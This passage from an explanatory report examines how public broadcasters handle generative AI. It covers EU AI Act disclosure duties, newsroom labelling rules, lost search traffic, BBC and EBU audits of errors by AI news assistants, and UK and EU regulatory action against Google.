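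Under the Act, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026, so by December 2026 publishers had been under both duties for four months. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that develop AI systems must also mark artificial output in a form that machines can detect and make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. A broadcaster that builds its own news chatbot may have to comply with these duties too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the marking duty for systems already on the market, but it did not propose changing the publishers' duties.

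The Act does not define "human review" or "editorial control", so it is unclear how thorough a check has to be. The invented newsroom translates 400 stories a week and checks 130 of them, so the other 270 get no human review. It could argue that its sampling and software checks amount to editorial control. A cautious lawyer would probably tell it to label the 270, or at least those on matters of public interest. The labels would also help readers, because unchecked translations are the most likely to contain an error nobody has caught.

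Because labels can reduce trust, the exception gives newsrooms a reason to have an editor approve a text and leave the label off. Approving a text takes much less time than properly checking it, so the law could encourage what Simon worried about, tired editors clicking through approvals.

*AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Article 50 gives news readers what they hope for. It mostly won't for the 94 per cent in the Trusting News survey. An editor reviews nearly everything a conventional newsroom writes with AI, so readers will often get no notice unless the newsroom chooses to give one.

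### Three items under four rules

In *Q&A with Peter Archer* (Borchardt, 2025), Archer says that the BBC labels AI wherever "the audience might be materially misled", which includes any output that people could mistake for real. In news, he says, it also discloses AI use that had a material or significant effect on the content or its production, as in a translated article. Laurent Frisch of Radio France told the EBU that his journalists must say very clearly when AI made the content possible, but needn't mention it if it was just a helper, "like Google search or Wikipedia".

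The table applies both rules, Gniffke's and Article 50 to three kinds of item.

| Item | Gniffke | BBC | Radio France | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article that AI has spell-checked | Disclose | No label | No label | No duty |
| Article that AI has translated | Disclose | Label | Depends on the newsroom | Disclose, unless someone reviewed it |
| Presenter's cloned voice | Disclose | Label | Label | Disclose |

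Only Gniffke's rule, taken literally, requires a notice when AI checks spelling. More than half of the people in the Reuters Institute's survey were comfortable with this use, and a notice would probably be of little use to them.

Radio France and the BBC differ on translated articles. Under Radio France's rule, a newsroom with its own translators could call the software a helper, since it would have published the article anyway, but Yle could not say this of its revived Russian service. Two identical translations could therefore be treated differently because one newsroom has more money. The BBC's rule treats both the same, which suits readers better. Readers need to know that the wording may be slightly off and that there is an original to compare it with, so the label should link to that original.

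All four rules require disclosure of a cloned voice. This is hard to do on radio because people tune in halfway through a programme. Anyone who switches on at twenty past will miss a notice at the top of the hour, so the station would have to repeat it with each bulletin. An AI-generated voice that resembles no real person may fall outside the Act's definition of a deepfake, but the BBC would still label it because listeners could mistake it for a human.

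Disclosure doesn't remove Gniffke's other doubt about cloning popular presenters. If people can hear their favourite voice at any hour, he said, "it might lose its value."

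## Dealing with AI search, chatbots and the companies behind them

A newsroom can check and label its own work, but companies such as Google and OpenAI decide how that work appears in an AI answer. Borchardt feared that journalism would lose visibility and then income as a result. There is now good evidence that fewer people click through to news sites, but much less on how this affects public broadcasters.

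### From a list of links to one answer

Google now often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its list of links, and its AI Mode answers questions like a chatbot. More than 2.5 billion people a month use AI Overviews and more than a billion use AI Mode, according to Google figures in InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026).

Many people who search online stop at the AI summary. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that people clicked on an ordinary search result 8 per cent of the time when an AI Overview appeared and 15 per cent of the time when it didn't. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1 per cent of the time, according to 陳 (2026), in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*. At those rates, a thousand searches bring websites 150 visits without the summary and about 90 with it. Part of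 the gap may come from the questions, because people who ask something simple are less likely to click anyway.

News sites have lost visits on a similar scale. The analytics company Chartbeat measured a 33 per cent fall in Google Search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. In the United States the fall was 38 per cent. The Reuters Institute, which cited these figures in its *Digital News Report 2026*, did not conclude that AI was solely responsible.

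Chatbots are a smaller part of the problem so far. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people in the same survey used one for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and 1 per cent called AI their main source. Use was highest in the youngest age group, at 17 per cent. Press Gazette noted that use was not rising in Britain and the United States.

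Only 4 per cent of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent from search engines. But most of the other 96 per cent don't use chatbots for news. Among all respondents who do, the share is 42 per cent, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure, with only one in four ChatGPT users saying they click through to links. Both surveys rely on self-reported behaviour, so they may overstate how often people click through.

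It is harder to measure whether readers forget who did the reporting. According to Advanced Television, Luis Jiménez of Eurovision News complained in July 2026 that AI companies were making bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences". No one seems to have studied yet whether people who get their news through AI are less willing to fund a public broadcaster.

Borchardt concluded that the greatest risks of AI are to journalism's business models, not to journalism itself. This is somewhat reassuring for a broadcaster funded by a levy. But a newspaper pays its reporters from the revenue it earns, so a threat to its business model soon becomes a threat to its journalism.

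### Who profits from a trusted name

The public's low trust in news from AI chatbots gives some support to the hope that fakes would send people back to trusted brands. The Reuters Institute found that only 20 per cent of the public trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent for news in general. Among chatbot users, however, 44 per cent trusted the news that chatbots gave them.

A trusted brand also makes an AI answer more believable. The BBC reported that its internal research had found people more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. A survey presented in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) also suggests this. The AI company therefore gets some benefit from the BBC's reputation, even though the user may not visit the BBC's website.

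Errors in AI summaries can also reduce trust in the BBC. In separate BBC research, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. The harm depends on how often the summaries are wrong.

### What the assistants got wrong

The BBC tested this in December 2024. It put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and prompted them to use BBC sources where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers on seven criteria, including accuracy, sourcing and context. The BBC reported in February 2025 that 51 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19 per cent introduced factual errors. For example, one Gemini answer included the false claim that Britain's National Health Service advises smokers not to quit by vaping. The NHS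 recommends vaping for that purpose.

The BBC and the EBU then ran a much larger test, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the same four assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. They used the free versions because most people do. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity didn't let users choose a model.

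The 271 journalists who rated the answers didn't know which assistant had written them. They marked each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing
- separating opinion from fact
- editorialisation, meaning opinions that the assistant added to a source
- context

The journalists rated 3,062 answers, but the headline result is based on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Of these, 45 per cent had at least one significant issue, though the rate varied a great deal between assistants.

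| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 per cent.

The 45 per cent can include answers that were entirely correct but had another problem, such as no direct link to a source. Significant accuracy problems, which could materially mislead a reader, affected 20 per cent of answers, and the four assistants were almost equal on this measure. That is still bad, and some of the errors were absurd. In one answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave his date of death as 21 April.

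Other answers could damage the broadcaster they cited. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France comedy segment as if it were news, altered the quotation and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* instead.

The test was probably easier for the assistants than ordinary use. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants could read material they usually can't. The organisers also had to choose the questions well in advance, which left out most fast-moving stories. On the other hand, the raters worked for organisations that are in dispute with the AI companies. Nobody scored human-written news summaries by the same criteria, so we don't know what percentage a hurried journalist would have got.

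Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent in six months. Significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31 to 25 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the first round had 362 answers and the second 237, and the first used paid versions of at least three of the assistants. The second round also had fewer fast-moving stories, which may explain some of the improvement.

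### Newer tests

The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research "on a rolling basis", but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 results. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default by the time those results came out. The 45 per cent figure therefore comes from mid-2025 products and is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of today's assistants.

In August 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. In one example from Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots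 mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. This matters because far more people see those summaries than ask a chatbot for news. The EBU and BBC had left AI Overviews out of their test because Google often didn't show them for current news.

Other findings are less encouraging. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on content from Russian state outlets under sanctions. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so subtly made conspiracy theories look legitimate. The assistants have probably become better at rejecting plainly false claims, but that doesn't mean they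 now credit and represent news sources properly.

### What a broadcaster can do

A broadcaster can license its content to AI companies, block them, sue them, join others in bargaining with them, or build its own services. In 2024, OpenAI had a deal with the publisher Axel Springer and faced a lawsuit from *The New York Times*. Kai Gniffke told Borchardt that ARD was "somewhere in between" and certainly wouldn't go to court.

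Gniffke thought it was in ARD's interest to make its content available to AI, "at least for training purposes", because ARD produces so much valuable material. He didn't elaborate, but he also said that if ARD left Meta's platforms, it would lose the people it can reach only there. A public broadcaster exists to inform people, and the public has already paid for its reporting, so it has less reason than a newspaper to withhold content until AI companies pay, and more reason to insist on correct attribution and visible links.

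Licensing can provide both money and such conditions, but a broadcaster should read the contract closely. Google's new deals prevent publishers that sign them from opting out of its AI features, according to *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026). A lawsuit could establish rights against a company that refuses to negotiate, but it would take years and a public broadcaster would be spending public money on it.

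Blocking AI crawlers is quick, and the BBC ordinarily does it. This gives a publisher something to bargain with, but AI assistants can still answer from other sources, which may be worse. If many careful newsrooms block crawlers and propaganda sites don't, the answers could deteriorate. By Pew's figures, a publisher that opts out of Google's AI Overviews gives up very few clicks. But opting out alone won't bring back many readers, because Google can write the summary from someone else's article and most people will still stop at the summary.

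The best argument for broadcasters bargaining together is that Google can easily replace one broadcaster's report on an election, but not the reports of every broadcaster in the country. The EBU says it is talking to the large technology companies on its members' behalf.

Broadcasters can instead build their own services, as Swedish Radio did with its news chat. Such a service can name its sources and link to them, but people have to seek it out. The Reuters Institute cautions that publishers who copy general AI functions risk falling behind the technology companies, and suggests that they focus on distinctive journalism.

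Building a chatbot doesn't necessarily make a newsroom independent either, since the language model inside it may come from one of the same companies. Borchardt expected generative AI to increase the media's dependence on them "by many degrees". She warned that as these companies build AI into everyday software, a newsroom's ethical guidelines might become an add-on to decisions made elsewhere. Swedish Radio experienced this dependence on a small scale when its headline tool suddenly stopped working well. Gniffke pointed out that most broadcasters already depend on Microsoft for office software, and thought only the EU could prevent "total dependency".

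Borchardt advised media organisations to use their power as customers, lobby for regulation, work with one another and be willing to say no. Saying no is easier for a newsroom that can switch suppliers. Yle's in-house tool combines several language models, which should make switching easier than it would be with a product tied to one.

### What the EBU asked for

On 11 June 2024, two weeks before the News Report came out, the EBU (2024) published a strategic paper on generative AI. The paper called for a coordinated approach to the use of members' data, the attribution and display of sources, and the prominence and verification of content. Prominence means making trusted news easy to find.

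The EBU and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA turned their demands into five principles in May 2025, listed in the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025):

1. **Permission.** AI companies may use news content only if its originator authorises it.
2. **Fair value.** Third parties that benefit from up-to-date, high-quality news must recognise its value fairly.
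3. **Attribution.** People must be able to see and reach the original source behind an AI answer.
4. **Plurality.** AI tools will benefit from drawing on a wide range of news media.
5. **Dialogue.** Technology companies should join formal talks on standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

Broadcasting and magazine associations from several continents endorsed the principles. Those on permission and attribution are specific enough for a regulator to enforce, but the one on plurality is more a prediction than a demand. The word "fairly" leaves the price open, which is probably why public broadcasters and commercial publishers could sign the same text, though their need for the money differs greatly.

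After the 2025 study, the EBU and its partners started the Facts In : Facts Out campaign, which FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN* describes as an invitation to collaborate. They also gave developers a toolkit that lists errors to monitor, such as an over-confident tone or a wrong credit for an agency story. The EBU also pressed regulators to enforce existing laws on media pluralism and digital services.

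### What regulators and Google have done

Britain has gone furthest. On 3 June 2026 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features and the fine-tuning of AI models. Google must also attribute content with clear links. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features. A broadcaster could use these figures to check how many readers an AI Overview sends it.

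Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google began testing an opt-out switch with some British sites on the day of the order and plans to extend it worldwide. A site that opts out gets no visits from the AI features but keeps its place in ordinary results, according to InternetUA. Google doesn't have to remove content that its models have already absorbed, as PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* explains.

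The order meets much of the EBU's demand for permission and attribution, but it applies only to Google in Britain and sets no price. The CMA expects that the right to withdraw will strengthen publishers in negotiations. The right is less useful to a publisher that has signed it away in one of Google's new deals. The CMA says it will consider further measures if publishers don't get a fair exchange.

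The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google pays publishers too little for content in AI summaries or sets unfair conditions for keeping it out, DW reported. The European Publishers Council, which represents commercial media companies, filed a formal complaint in February 2026. It argued that Google had changed from a service that sends people to publishers into an "answer engine" that replaces those publishers (European Publishers Council, 2026).

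In July 2026 the Commission ruled under another law, the Digital Markets Act, that Google had favoured its own services in search. Google has proposed applying the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to the European Publishers Council's *Leading European publishers welcome European Commission's DMA decision against Google*. This could affect how prominently Google displays its own answers, but it doesn't settle what Google owes for the journalism in them. The antitrust investigation covers that question, but according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct*, the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it.
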